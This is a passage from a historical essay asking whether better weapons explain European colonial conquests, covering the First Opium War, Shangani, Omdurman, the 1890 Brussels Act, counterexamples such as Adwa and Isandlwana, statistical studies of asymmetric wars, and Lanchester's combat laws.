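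In May the *Nemesis* fought off fire-boats and shore batteries near Canton, and her captain found a safe landing place for the army. The Victorian Web calls her "invincible" in this fighting. Britain's lead on land was much smaller, because its infantry still used muzzle-loaders. Outside the city, rain soaked an Indian company's flintlock muskets, and local militia surrounded the company until marines with newer muskets arrived.

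Steam power contributed most to Britain's victory in the First Opium War in 1842. Steamers towed sailing warships and troopships up the Yangtze to Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal crossed the river. The canal carried grain to Beijing, so the British could threaten the capital's food supply. The Chinese government accepted peace in August, with a British fleet off Nanjing.

In the First Opium War, Britain used about 12,000 soldiers, more than half of them Indian, and some 7,000 sailors. China nominally had more than 200,000 soldiers, but they were spread along a long coast. The usual figures for deaths in battle are 69 British and perhaps 3,000 Chinese. Disease killed far more men on the British side than battle did, including 448 of the garrison on the island of Chusan in the second half of 1840 alone. China had to pay 21 million silver dollars, of which 12 million covered Britain's war expenses.

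Britain kept Hong Kong until 1997, apart from the Japanese occupation of 1941 to 1945. It never governed China itself, but it fought a second war from 1856 to 1860 to extend its trading rights there, and it gave up its legal privileges in China in 1943.

### Shangani

In October 1893 the British South Africa Company, which Cecil Rhodes ran under a royal charter, invaded the Ndebele kingdom in what is now western Zimbabwe. Its main force had about 700 volunteers, along with African auxiliaries and five Maxim guns. Before dawn on 25 October, the Ndebele attacked the company's camp near the Shangani River. The defenders fired from inside a ring of wagons.

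Library of War's *The Maxim Gun in Colonial Africa* reports that 3,000 to 6,000 Ndebele attacked and several hundred died, while the Company's losses were minimal. Other accounts put the Ndebele dead at 1,500, but nobody made a reliable count. LibreTexts' *The Role of Military Technology in Colonial Domination* says the whole kingdom had 80,000 spearmen and 20,000 riflemen, which is hard to believe because its entire population was probably not much larger.

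The Ndebele did have modern rifles. In 1888 Rhodes's agents had offered King Lobengula 1,000 Martini-Henrys and 100,000 cartridges in return for mining rights. But his soldiers had little practice with the rifles, often fired too high, and had no machine guns. They lost again a week later at Bembezi, and Lobengula abandoned his capital.

The Maxims protected only the troops who had them. In December a patrol of more than thirty men crossed the Shangani without a Maxim to pursue the king, and the Ndebele killed them all.

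The Company's cash spending understates the cost of the war, because it paid its men largely with what they conquered. It promised each volunteer a 6,000-acre farm, mining claims and a share of captured cattle. In 1896 the Ndebele rebelled while most of the Company's police were away after a failed raid on the Transvaal. The Company nearly lost the country and needed British troops to regain control. Company rule lasted until 1923, and white settlers then governed until 1980.

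### Omdurman

In the 1880s a religious leader known as the Mahdi drove Egypt out of Sudan. His successor, the Khalifa Abdullah, ruled from Omdurman, across the Nile from Khartoum. Sir Herbert Kitchener, the British commander of the Egyptian army, invaded in 1896 but took two and a half years to reach Omdurman.

He spent much of that time building a railway. According to War History Online's *Battle of Omdurman*, it was 385 miles long and bypassed a great bend in the Nile where rapids blocked the river. British Battles' *Battle of Omdurman* describes trains carrying three new gunboats in pieces for assembly farther up the Nile.

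Kitchener reached Omdurman on 1 September 1898 with 25,800 men, about 8,000 of them British and the rest Egyptian and Sudanese. He had 44 artillery pieces and 20 Maxims on land, and another 36 guns and 24 Maxims on gunboats. The Khalifa had roughly 50,000 men, of whom Weapons and Warfare estimates perhaps 15,000 had rifles.

Churchill, who rode with the British cavalry, writes that Kitchener's officers most feared an attack that night, when their men could open fire only within 400 yards. The Khalifa waited until daylight and sent about 15,000 men across an open plain. Churchill thought the Khalifa's plan ingenious except for one "extraordinary miscalculation of the power of modern weapons".

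The artillery opened fire at about 3,000 yards, well beyond the useful range of the rifles. About twenty shells hit one Mahdist division in the first minute after it came into view, and its dense formation broke into thin lines. Rifles and Maxim guns then stopped the advance. When survivors took cover in hollows, shells bursting overhead drove them out and the infantry shot them as they ran.

The gunboats guarded the ends of the line and saved the Camel Corps. Mahdist infantry moved faster than the camels on the rocky hills to the north and were about to cut the corps off from the main army when a gunboat came close to the bank and stopped them with Maxims, quick-firing guns and rifles.

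The Maxim clearly did not win the battle alone, although popular accounts often suggest it did. Nobody counted how many men each weapon killed. LibreTexts says four Maxims killed 20,000 men, but about 40 Maxims were present and about 10,000 men died. Churchill counts 9,700 Mahdist dead, of whom more than 2,000 had died in the first attack by eight o'clock, so most died later.

A brigade of Sudanese and Egyptian soldiers under Hector MacDonald did much of the later fighting. Kitchener had set out for the city too early, and the brigade was isolated when 15,000 Mahdists attacked it from one side and a second army came from another. The Sudanese fired wildly until they had barely three rounds left each. The nearest attackers were within 100 yards when a British battalion arrived and drove them back. Churchill thinks the brigade would have been almost lost if the two attacks had come together,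 though he doubts that this would have changed the result of the battle.

At Omdurman, the British gave up their advantage in firepower once, when the 21st Lancers charged with lances and swords into a hidden mass of infantry. In two minutes, 70 of fewer than 400 men were dead or wounded, about a seventh of Kitchener's total casualties. EBSCO's *Battle of Omdurman* gives that total as 48 dead and 434 wounded. Churchill puts the Mahdist wounded at 10,000 to 16,000, with another 5,000 taken prisoner.

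The weapons were also less effective against an enemy who stayed behind defences. In April, Kitchener had attacked a much smaller Mahdist army in its fortified camp on the Atbara River. World History Encyclopedia gives his losses there as 493 wounded, slightly more than at Omdurman.

Churchill gives the total cost of the war as 2,354,354 Egyptian pounds, each worth slightly more than a British pound. The railway cost 1,181,372, the gunboats 154,934, the telegraph 21,825 and everything else less than a million. Britain contributed £800,000 and Egypt paid the rest.

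The Khalifa escaped, and Kitchener's forces did not kill him until November 1899. Britain and Egypt jointly ruled Sudan until 1956, though Darfur in the west kept its own sultan until 1916.

| | First Opium War | Shangani | Omdurman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning side | About 19,000 soldiers and sailors | About 700 volunteers, plus auxiliaries | 25,800 |
| Losing side | More than 200,000 on paper | 3,000 to 6,000 | About 50,000 |
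| Winners killed | 69 in battle | A handful | 48 |
| Losers killed | Perhaps 3,000 | Several hundred to 1,500 | 9,700 |
| Cost | 12 million silver dollars, charged to China | Unknown, partly paid in land | £E2.35 million for the whole war |
| Control | Hong Kong until 1997 | Until 1980 | Until 1956 |

### Were the tools enough?

Omdurman supports Headrick's argument about cost. Britain and Egypt took Sudan, a country more than a thousand miles across, for less than £2.5 million, much of it spent on a railway that Egypt kept. But Europeans had also conquered cheaply without industrial weapons. Restating the Obvious (2017), a blog post on *The Tools of Empire*, highlights Headrick's own contrast between India, which Britain took over at little expense, and Algeria, which France conquered at great expense soon afterwards. Britain had recruited Indian soldiers and paid them from Indian taxes.

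Quinine is a weaker part of the argument. Macmillan's *Tools for Empire Building*, a textbook page, states that it let Europeans "move safely into the African interior". But France conquered Madagascar in 1895, long after the drug became available, even though disease, mostly malaria, killed more than 5,000 of its men. Fighting killed about 25. Quinine could save many lives if an army used it properly, but a government willing to accept the deaths could conquer without it.

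Headrick later became more cautious. A review of his later book in the journal Connections describes the tools as necessary but not sufficient, and notes that he now gives more weight to chance. The campaigns in Africa support this view. Kitchener could not have fed his army without the railway or filled its ranks without Egyptian and Sudanese recruits, and the Khalifa helped him by attacking in daylight. The blog post reports that Headrick thought information and organisation mattered more than machines. That explanation fits Kitchener's slow advance better than one centred on the Maxim gun.

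### Keeping modern rifles out of Africa

European states could also preserve their lead by refusing to sell modern weapons. As their armies changed to breech-loaders, they flooded the world market with cheap second-hand muzzle-loaders, and many Africans bought them. In the Brussels Act of 2 July 1890, seventeen governments agreed to limit this trade. The act appears in the U.S. Statutes at Large as *General Act—Slave Trade*.

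The Act covered Africa from 20 degrees north to 22 degrees south, an area that included Omdurman and the Ndebele kingdom. Importers had to leave all firearms in a government-supervised warehouse. Officials could release only smoothbore flintlocks and ordinary gunpowder for general sale, and could not release even these for sale in regions with a slave trade. Colonial governments could still arm their own forces with breech-loaders and magazine rifles, and individuals could get permits if they guaranteed not to pass a weapon on.

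The stated purpose was to suppress the slave trade and wars between African peoples. For the same purpose, the Act recommended railways, river steamers, telegraph lines and fortified posts, most of which are also on Headrick's list. In effect, the signatories kept modern rifles for themselves and left African buyers with a type of gun that European armies had dropped 50 years earlier.

The Act came too late to explain the victories at Shangani and Omdurman. Lobengula had already received rifles from Rhodes's agents, and the Mahdists had captured many of theirs from Egyptian armies in the 1880s. The Act was more useful for stopping conquered peoples from rearming, and the 1899 agreement that set up British and Egyptian rule in Sudan called for "special attention" to its enforcement.

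Rivalry between European states also weakened the ban. Churchill mentions a recent European quick-firing gun among the Khalifa's weapons and says that Ethiopia got most of its arms through French channels. Emperor Menelik of Ethiopia had joined the Brussels agreement, according to WordDisk's *Brussels Conference Act of 1890*. That gave him a legal claim to import modern weapons as a government arming its own forces, and his army used such weapons to defeat Italy at Adwa in 1896.

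## When did better weapons fail to decide the outcome?

Ethiopia's victory at Adwa is famous partly because it seems unusual. By Restall's count, more Spanish expeditions failed than succeeded, but general histories cover Mexico and Peru, and few people can name one of the failures. Anyone who judges the value of better weapons from famous conquests will probably overestimate it because of selection bias, since the outcome of a case affects whether it gets into the sample.

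Suppose that 80 expeditions have better weapons than their opponents and 20 do not, and that half of each group succeed. Of the 50 successful expeditions, 40 have better weapons. Someone who studied only those 50 might credit the weapons for their success, even though the weapons make no difference.

A fair test has to include cases where the better-armed side failed, and wars in which neither side had a lead. The table sorts some cases by how the war or campaign ended for the European side, rather than by the result of a single battle.

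| | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Clear lead in important weapons | Spain in Mexico and Peru; Britain in the First Opium War, Zululand, Tauranga and Sudan | The Dutch on Taiwan; Spain in Florida and southern Chile |
| Little or no lead | The East India Company against the Marathas and the Sikhs | Italy in Ethiopia |

Every box in the table has an entry, so a technological lead was neither necessary nor sufficient for victory. The cases are not a random sample, so the table cannot show how often a lead brought victory. Famous defeats can also mislead, because people remember them for being surprising.

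### Fort Zeelandia, 1661–1662

The Dutch East India Company governed its colony on Taiwan from Fort Zeelandia, on a sandbar off the south-west coast. Zheng Chenggong, a Chinese commander whom Europeans called Koxinga, was fighting for the fallen Ming dynasty against the Qing and needed a new base. In April 1661 he landed with about 25,000 men, while the fort had about 900 soldiers.

The Dutch led only in their ships and the bastioned fort, the two exceptions to the parity Andrade describes. The fort was effective at first. When Koxinga tried to batter down its walls in May, fire from the bastions hit his gunners from the side and drove them off with heavy losses. A small Dutch ship also sailed against the monsoon to Batavia, the company's headquarters on Java, and fetched help.

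The Dutch did badly outside the walls. Captain Thomas Pedel led 240 musketeers along the sandbar, expecting the Chinese to run after a few volleys. Instead, the Chinese stood their ground and surrounded him. Pedel and more than a hundred of his men died. The relief fleet brought some 700 men, but its attack in the shallow water near the fort failed.

Koxinga then set out to starve the garrison. In December a sergeant deserted and told him that a small outwork on a nearby hill overlooked the fort. Koxinga's guns destroyed the outwork in January, and the Dutch surrendered on 1 February 1662 and never recovered the colony.

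### Isandlwana, 1879

The Zulu victory at Isandlwana was bloodier but changed much less. Most of the roughly 1,800 men on the British side died, along with at least 1,000 Zulus. The British Martini-Henry was a single-shot rifle, though Tollast and Watling call it a repeating rifle. The Zulus also had several thousand firearms, mostly old muskets.

Lord Chelmsford, the British commander, had marched off with about half his force to look for the Zulu army, which was only a few miles from his camp. Nobody had dug a trench around the camp or drawn its wagons into a ring. The defenders formed a thin line well in front of the tents, and the Zulus ran round both ends of it.

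After Isandlwana, the British avoided the same mistake by fighting from behind defences. On the evening of that battle, about 150 men at Rorke's Drift, a nearby mission station, held off more than 3,000 Zulus from behind a wall of grain bags and biscuit boxes. At Kambula in March, about 2,000 men inside a ring of wagons and a small earth fort beat some 20,000 Zulus. Many of these Zulus had fought at Isandlwana, and some carried captured Martini-Henry rifles.

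Tollast and Watling warn against drawing general lessons from single battles like Isandlwana, because the outcome often results from a commander's error that tells us little about the rest of the campaign. The British victory at Kambula supports their warning. Isandlwana ended the first British invasion and delayed the conquest by some months, but Britain sent reinforcements. In July, British forces defeated the Zulu army again and burned the royal capital at Ulundi.

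Koxinga's victory lasted because the Dutch East India Company had no second army to send. Britain, by contrast, could ship in thousands more soldiers to fight the Zulu, who could not easily replace their losses.

### Gate Pā, 1864

At Gate Pā, a Māori fortified position (pā) near Tauranga in New Zealand, the British lead was mainly in artillery. Lieutenant-General Duncan Cameron attacked it on 29 April 1864 with about 1,700 men. Some 230 Māori under Rawiri Puhirake defended it, mostly with muskets and shotguns.

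Cameron's guns, including one that fired 110-pound projectiles, bombarded the pā for most of the day. The defenders sheltered in covered trenches while much of the fire fell on a light fence in front of the trenches. In the afternoon about 300 of Cameron's men stormed in through a gap. Hidden defenders shot them at close range, and the attackers fled. The British lost 31 dead and 80 wounded. About 25 defenders died, and the rest slipped away during the night.

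In *Civilized Barbarism* (2023), a study of colonial wars, the political scientist Paul MacDonald describes withdrawal to fortifications or rough ground as a common way to cancel out European firepower. But fortifications took time to dig. On 21 June the British caught Puhirake's men at Te Ranga, a few miles inland, before they had finished their trenches. More than a hundred Māori died there, including Puhirake. The Tauranga tribes soon made peace, and the government took part of their land.

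### Adwa, 1896

Adwa was a different kind of defeat, because Italy had little technological lead over Ethiopia. Italy itself had supplied some of Emperor Menelik's modern rifles when it still hoped to make him a client. He brought about 100,000 men to Adwa, most of them with firearms, and some 40 cannon. General Oreste Baratieri had 17,700 men, more than a third of them Eritrean, and 56 cannon.

Menelik's army was running out of food and would soon have had to leave, but the government in Rome was pressing Baratieri to act. On the night of 29 February he sent his brigades forward by separate tracks with a poor map. One brigade went miles too far, and the Ethiopians beat the scattered force one brigade after another.

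About 6,000 men died on the Italian side at Adwa in 1896. Estimates of the Ethiopian dead run from about 4,000 to 7,000, so the loss ratio was close to one to one, compared with about 200 to one at Omdurman two years later. Better leadership might have saved Baratieri's army, but he could not have won a victory as lopsided as Kitchener's. In October Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence, although it kept Eritrea. It did not invade again until 1935, when it had aircraft and poison gas.

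In *Networks of Domination* (2014), MacDonald cites Ethiopia's victory at Adwa as evidence against the view that Europeans conquered because they had better-armed and better-organised forces. In *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 6* (McAllister, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015), a debate with MacDonald about the book, the reviewer Peter Liberman replies that Adwa is an exception that supports this view, because Menelik had built up an unusually large stock of modern rifles. Liberman has the better argument, because the victory shows the value of closing a gap in weapons but is little evidence about armies that could not close one.

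### The East India Company's wars

Better evidence against the importance of weapons comes from India, where Britain beat armies about as well armed as its own. In 1803 the East India Company, a British trading company with its own army, fought two leaders of the Maratha confederacy, a loose group of states that dominated western and central India. One of them, Daulat Rao Sindhia, had infantry drilled by European officers, and his foundries made cannon that British officers admired.

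Arthur Wellesley, the future Duke of Wellington, had fewer than 10,000 men at Assaye on 23 September. The Marathas had several times as many men and about a hundred guns. Wellesley won, but nearly 1,600 of his men were killed or wounded. In the north, General Gerard Lake also beat Sindhia's battalions, again with heavy losses. He wrote that the result would have been very doubtful if the battalions had still had their French officers.

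They had lost those officers partly because the Company offered money to Europeans who would leave Sindhia's service. The Company paid reliably because it could borrow from Indian bankers, who expected it to repay them from the taxes of Bengal. Maratha soldiers often waited months for their wages. Regular pay helped the Company recruit Indians, who made up most of its army.

The East India Company's Maratha opponents did not fight together. The Peshwa, the confederacy's nominal head, had fled from a rival chief, Yashwantrao Holkar, and accepted Company troops in return for protection. Holkar stayed out of the war of 1803 and fought the Company alone the following year.

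The Sikh kingdom of Punjab was an even more dangerous enemy. Its ruler Ranjit Singh had hired veterans of Napoleon's armies to train his troops, and his artillery was at least as good as the Company's. At Ferozeshah in December 1845, the Company's army lost about 2,400 men killed and wounded in two days and was nearly out of ammunition. A fresh Sikh force then arrived, but its commander, Tej Singh, withdrew. Many people at the time and since have accused him of treachery. The charge is plausible because a string of murders had followed Ranjit Singh's death in 1839, and some Sikh leaders feared their own army more than they feared the British.

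The Company won that war in February 1846. It took some territory and sold Kashmir to Gulab Singh, a powerful noble who had kept his troops out of the fighting. In a second war, it suffered about 2,300 more casualties at Chillianwala in January 1849. Five weeks later, at Gujrat, it brought up nearly a hundred guns against about 60 and won with fewer than a hundred of its men killed. By then the Company had an advantage in artillery, but because it had more guns, not better-designed ones. Britain annexed Punjab and held it until 1947.

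### Local allies as an explanation

In *Networks of Domination*, MacDonald argues that conquest was easiest where the invader already had many ties to local elites and those elites had few ties to one another. The invader's ties helped it find reliable collaborators, who supplied soldiers, money and information. The elites' lack of ties to one another made it hard for them to organise resistance. He tests this theory on British conquests in India from 1798 to 1805, southern Africa from 1842 to 1854 and Nigeria from 1884 to 1897.

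Awadh, a large state in northern India, is one of MacDonald's examples. After its ruler died in 1797, members of the royal family competed for the throne and for British help. Liberman accepts that such divisions mattered but doubts MacDonald's explanation of them. The relatives presumably knew each other very well, so their rivalry did not come from a lack of contact. Liberman also points out that Britain conquered the divided peoples of the Niger Delta despite having few earlier ties to them.

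Adria Lawrence, another reviewer in the debate, asks why the ties had to exist before the invasion, since conquerors could also make useful allies during it. She thinks MacDonald's African cases show this. Cortés's alliance with Tlaxcala supports her point, since he had no connection with the Tlaxcalans until he fought them. Existing ties could also break down, as in Morocco, where people who had worked with France for years stopped trusting it once they saw that it meant to take over.

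The First Opium War is harder to explain with MacDonald's theory. The historian Michael Neiberg argues that Britain had few local partners in China and won mainly through technology and organisation. MacDonald answers that internal revolts, above all the Taiping Rebellion, weakened the Qing. But that rebellion began several years after the First Opium War ended, so it can help explain only the Second Opium War.

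Liberman's strongest point is that nearly half of the overseas conquests MacDonald counts since 1815 took place in the 1880s and 1890s, when European armies had new rifles that had not yet spread widely. Liberman cannot think of a social change in so many places at once that would explain the surge, and MacDonald did not address this in his reply. African and Asian elites had been divided long before 1880. Their divisions help explain which societies fell quickly, but the new weapons better explain why so many fell within twenty years.

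### Strong and weak sides since 1800

Statistical studies try to count every war of a given kind, which avoids some of the bias of relying on famous cases. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, asked how often sides beat much stronger opponents. He measured power by multiplying a side's population by the size of its armed forces. He halved the stronger side's score, because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere, and kept only wars in which the halved score was at least five times the weaker side's.

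For example, a state with 20 million people and 200,000 soldiers scores 4 trillion, or 2 trillion after halving. It counts as the strong side against an opponent that scores 400 billion or less, such as a state with 5 million people and 80,000 soldiers.

In the book that grew out of the article, Arreguín-Toft found 200 such wars between 1800 and 2003. The strong side won 71.5 per cent of them, but it won less often over time.

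| Period | Wars | Won by the strong side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% |

"Strong" here means having more people and more soldiers. Arreguín-Toft treats technology as something that multiplies or divides power and leaves it out of the score, so his figures do not directly test the value of better weapons. Still, strong sides won slightly less often in the second half of the nineteenth century, when breech-loaders and machine guns appeared, than in the age of the musket, which is hard to explain if weapons decided these wars.

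With so few wars, the drop from 88.2 to 79.5 per cent could easily be chance. Better weapons may also have led states to take on harder wars. If so, weapons could have made many more conquests possible without raising the share of wars that the strong side won. That would fit both the surge of conquests that Liberman describes and Headrick's argument that new tools made conquest cheaper.

Arreguín-Toft attributes the defeats to strategy. The strong side can attack the enemy's armed forces directly, or it can use what he calls barbarism, which means deliberately harming civilians and prisoners to break resistance. The weak side can meet the attack directly or wage guerrilla war. He predicts that the strong side will win when both sides fight directly or neither does, and lose when only one does. An army built for pitched battles, for instance, will struggle against guerrillas who avoid them.

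The French Ministry of Defence (2013) reprints his main result in a note on the book. Strong sides won 76.8 per cent of the 151 wars in which both sides used the same approach and 36.4 per cent of the 22 in which their approaches differed. The gap is large, but the second figure represents only eight wins. The percentages also imply that weak sides won about 35 wars in which the approaches matched and 14 in which they differed, so about 70 per cent of their victories came in wars that the theory expected them to lose.

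The political scientist Andrew Mack had earlier argued that weak sides can win because they are fighting to survive and so care more, while the public or rival leaders in a strong state eventually tire of the war. Arreguín-Toft objects that this cannot explain why weak sides have won more often over time. If a gap in power always produced a similar gap in determination, weak sides should have won about as often in 1850 as in 1950.

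### Armies against insurgents

Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, studied 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 and found that governments and occupying armies won roughly 80 per cent of them before the First World War and roughly 40 per cent afterwards. They attribute the decline to mechanisation, which they measure by the number of soldiers an army has for each vehicle. Nineteenth-century armies had to get food and transport locally, so their soldiers dealt with the population and learned who the insurgents were. Soldiers who live on large bases and patrol in vehicles learn much less.

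Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson found that in wars against insurgents, more mechanised armies were more likely to lose, as were foreign occupiers and armies whose opponents had outside support. They also compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003 and 2004 and found that the one with fewer vehicles did better. Ryan Van Wie and Jacob Walden later studied the same question more closely, using the rotation of American and British units through Iraq. They concluded that an army's equipment and how commanders use it both matter.

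Mechanisation cannot explain why some colonial armies won and others lost before 1914, when hardly any had motor vehicles. In *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, MacDonald (2013) also challenges it as an explanation for the later decline in victories over insurgents, along with military doctrine and better-armed, more determined insurgents. He instead emphasises the colonial origins of these wars. Many of the nineteenth-century victories in data on such wars were colonial, and an empire that crushed a revolt with the help of local allies was in a very different position from one that faced a national independence movement in 1950.

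### What the numbers cannot separate

Neither MacDonald's *Civilized Barbarism* nor Hariri and Wingender's data show how often the side with better weapons won colonial wars. *Civilized Barbarism* covers 193 cases of states taking part in colonial wars between 1816 and 2003, including 18 missing from earlier collections, but it is mainly about how armies treated civilians, not who won. It finds that 76 per cent of states in colonial wars targeted civilians, compared with 31 per cent in wars between states. Hariri and Wingender's data record weapons but leave out most colonial campaigns.

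MacDonald's figures also cast some doubt on how older studies classified wars. An earlier study of 84 colonial and imperial wars by the political scientist Alexander Downes found that only 29 per cent of colonial powers targeted civilians. MacDonald thinks his own figure is so much higher because he had more cases and could use recent histories that uncovered abuses. Arreguín-Toft's test depends on deciding which strong sides used barbarism, so he may have put some wars in the wrong group if his sources missed as many abuses.

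A bigger difficulty is that many things changed together in the twentieth century. Modern rifles spread, nationalism grew, armies acquired vehicles, empires lost legitimacy and outside powers began to arm rebels. About 200 wars are too few to separate their effects reliably, especially because the strongest states also tended to have the best weapons, the most money and the most ships.

These collections also leave out small wars. MacDonald requires at least 1,000 deaths over the whole conflict, and Arreguín-Toft requires an average of 1,000 battle deaths a year. Neither would include a ruler who gave in at the sight of a stronger fleet, as the king of Hormuz did in 1515. The collections therefore miss some of the easiest conquests, where a lead in weapons may have mattered most.

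## How much better must weapons be to beat a larger force?

A simple model of battle gives a rough estimate of how large a lead a small force needs, which statistics on past wars cannot show. To match a force *n* times its size, a side needs each of its soldiers or ships to be between *n* and *n*² times as effective as an enemy's. The required multiple is close to *n*² if the larger side can use all its numbers at once, and close to *n* if it cannot.

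Frederick Lanchester (1916), a British engineer, set out the best-known version in *Aircraft in Warfare*. He argued that in a sword fight one man usually faces one opponent, while any extra men wait behind the line. With long-range guns the extra men can all fire, so each man on the smaller side comes under more fire than he can return.

### The square law and the linear law

Let *A* and *B* be the numbers of units on the two sides. Each of *A*'s units puts *a* enemy units out of action per minute, and each of *B*'s units puts out *b*. If every unit can fire at any enemy, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

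d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

Multiplying the first equation by *aA* and the second by *bB* makes both right-hand sides equal to −*abAB*. That means *aA*² and *bB*² always fall at the same rate, so the difference between them never changes:

*aA*² − *bB*² = constant

Under Lanchester's square law, two forces of sizes *A* and *B*, with effectiveness per unit *a* and *b*, are equal when *a*/*b* = (*B*/*A*)². If *a*/*b* is greater than this, *A* wins a fight to the finish. A side outnumbered *n* to 1 therefore needs *n*² times its opponent's effectiveness per unit to match it.

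If the battle is a series of duels, extra numbers do not speed up the killing of any one opponent. *A* loses *b* units for every *a* that *B* loses, so *aA* − *bB* stays constant. Under this linear law, a side outnumbered *n* to one needs only *n* times the effectiveness. The law also holds when both sides fire into an area without aiming at individuals, because a larger force then offers more targets.

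Lanchester's own example is a machine gun that does as much damage as 16 riflemen. Under the square law, it takes 250 machine-gunners to match 1,000 riflemen, although 63 would have about the same firepower. Each of the 250 gunners draws the fire that four riflemen would have shared, so he lasts a quarter as long and does only as much damage in that time as four riflemen would in a full lifespan.

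Now take 10 new ships against 20 old ones, in a battle that goes on until one side has nothing left:

| Effectiveness of a new ship (old ship = 1) | Result under the square law | Result under the linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Old side wins with 14.1 ships left | Break-even |
| 3 | Old side wins with 10 left | New side wins with 3.3 left |
| 4 | Break-even | New side wins with 5 left |
| 6 | New side wins with 5.8 left | New side wins with 6.7 left |
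| 12 | New side wins with 8.2 left | New side wins with 8.3 left |

If each new ship is six times as effective as an old one, for instance, the square law gives 6 × 10² − 20² = 200. When the old ships are all gone, 6*A*² still equals 200, so *A*, the number of new ships left, is about 5.8. Raising effectiveness from 3 to 6 therefore turns the loss of the whole fleet into a victory with more than half the ships left. Doubling effectiveness again saves only 2.4 more ships.

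The square law also implies that dividing a force weakens it. A force that fights in four equal parts, one after another, has only a quarter of the strength it would have if it fought together. Baratieri's four brigades at Adwa came close to fighting this way.

Hand-to-hand fighting follows the linear law more closely than the square law. If Cortés's 250 remaining men could maintain the seventeen-to-one loss ratio of the first ambush at Tlaxcala, they were a match for 4,250 opponents under the linear law but only about 1,030 under the square law. The Spaniards therefore had good reason to stay in close formation, where few enemies could reach each man at once.

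### Earlier naval versions

American naval officers had reached the same result before Lanchester. Lieutenant J. V. Chase derived it in 1902 for war games at the Naval War College, but the navy kept his paper secret until 1972. Commander Bradley Fiske published a version in a 1905 prize essay, as Weiss (1962) pointed out in *The Fiske Model of Warfare*. A Russian, M. Osipov, published similar equations in 1915, apparently without knowing of Lanchester's. According to the Dupuy Institute (2017), an American military history centre, Osipov raised numbers to the power of 3/2 instead of squaring them.

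Chase's version is more useful for ship design because it splits effectiveness into hitting power and staying power, the amount of damage a ship can take before it stops fighting. Hughes (1992) explains in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat* that a ship's effectiveness is the product of the two. A fleet can therefore match an enemy with twice as many ships if each of its own ships hits twice as hard and can take twice as much damage. Chase doubted that a designer could double staying power by building one big ship in place of two small ones.

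By his equation, about seven *Dreadnoughts*, each with twice the heavy broadside of a pre-dreadnought but no more staying power, would have matched ten pre-dreadnoughts. Each cost a fifth more than a *Lord Nelson*, so seven cost as much as eight or nine of the older ships. *Dreadnought* was a good buy by this measure, but a fleet of them could not have beaten twice its number in a straightforward gun battle. The calculation leaves out the pre-dreadnoughts' lighter guns, which would have helped them at short range, and *Dreadnought*'s speed, which could have let her stay out of that range.

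### Range, and why the laws understate Omdurman

At Omdurman the Khalifa had about twice as many men as Kitchener. To break even, Kitchener's soldiers needed to be nearly four times as effective as the Khalifa's under the square law and about twice as effective under the linear law. If they were ten times as effective, which is roughly how much faster a Lee-Metford fired than a musket, they should have lost nearly 1,800 men under the square law or 970 under the linear law while killing 9,700 Mahdists. They actually lost 48, which implies an effectiveness ratio of about 350 under the square law and about 200 under the linear law.

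The laws are inaccurate here because they assume both sides can hurt each other from the start. Most Mahdists had no rifles, and a man with a spear was harmless until he reached the enemy line, so *b* was close to zero for much of the battle. The Khalifa also attacked in stages and so lost part of the benefit of his numbers.

Range can produce a sharp threshold. A defender with a Lee-Metford had time to fire about 80 rounds while the attackers crossed 800 yards. If one round in forty hits, each defender stops two attackers, so a force twice as large as the defenders never reaches them. If only one in eighty hits, half of that force gets through and meets the defenders in equal numbers. A night attack would have had a similar effect to bad shooting, because it would have halved the distance over which the defenders could fire.

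Lanchester saw that the larger side might do well to accept heavy losses to get close. He imagined 100 machine-gunners against 1,200 riflemen. At long range, where each side can only fire at an area, the riflemen lose 16 men for each gunner they kill, so all of them die and 25 gunners survive. If the riflemen advance to a range where they can aim at individual gunners, the square law applies, and they win even if half of them fall on the way, because 600² is more than twice 16 × 100². The Khalifa's decision to close with the enemy was therefore reasonable in principle, but his men had too much open ground to cross.

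Armour can have the same effect as range. As long as wooden ships could not pierce *Virginia*'s plates, their number hardly mattered. Neither law limits how many such ships she could have sunk, but the equations leave out supply. In practice she would eventually have run out of ammunition, as MacDonald's brigade nearly did at Omdurman.

### Morale and skill

Real battles also end long before one side is wiped out. Fowler (1995), in *De Physica Belli*, looked at 107 historical battles and found only eight in which either side lost more than 40 per cent of its strength. About half of the forces in his data lost less than an eighth of their strength.

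Ending a battle early does not change the break-even points if both sides can bear the same percentage of losses, because at break-even they lose the same percentage throughout. But it matters a great deal if one side gives up at a lower percentage of losses. In the example of 10 new ships against 20 old ones, the square law predicts that the new side will lose if its ships are only three times as effective. If the old side retreats after losing four ships, however, the new side wins after losing about 2.8 of its 10, provided its crews are willing to keep fighting through those losses.

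Skill is part of *a* and *b*, but a weapon's specifications don't show it. In the opening phase at Jutland, Beatty had six battlecruisers against five German ones, so each German ship needed to be 1.44 times as effective to break even. The German ships had mostly smaller guns, yet each scored more than four times as many hits as a British ship. A prediction based only on the ships and guns would have wrongly favored the British.

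### Tests against real battles

The Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018) notes that researchers have spent much more effort extending the equations than checking them. The first well-known test was Engel's *A Verification of Lanchester's Law* (1954), which used American casualty reports from Iwo Jima, an island the United States captured from Japan in February and March 1945. The square law closely matched the daily number of American troops still in action. Samz's *Some Comments on Engel's "A Verification of Lanchester's Law"* (1972) found that the law also fitted a revised set of figures.

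Engel's estimates imply that each Japanese soldier was about five times as effective as each American. The Americans landed about 73,000 men against 21,500 Japanese, or 3.4 to 1, so under the square law the Japanese needed to be more than eleven times as effective to match them. The Japanese advantage came mainly from caves, bunkers and months of preparation, not from better weapons.

Iwo Jima is weaker support for the square law than it first appears. *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima Data* (Stymfal, 2022) repeated the test using R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect. The square law scored 0.994 and the linear law 0.903, but many formulas in between also scored above 0.99. No daily figures exist for Japanese losses, so half of the model is unchecked. The rate at which Japanese soldiers inflicted losses also varied widely from day to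 day and tended to fall, whereas Lanchester's equations treat it as constant.

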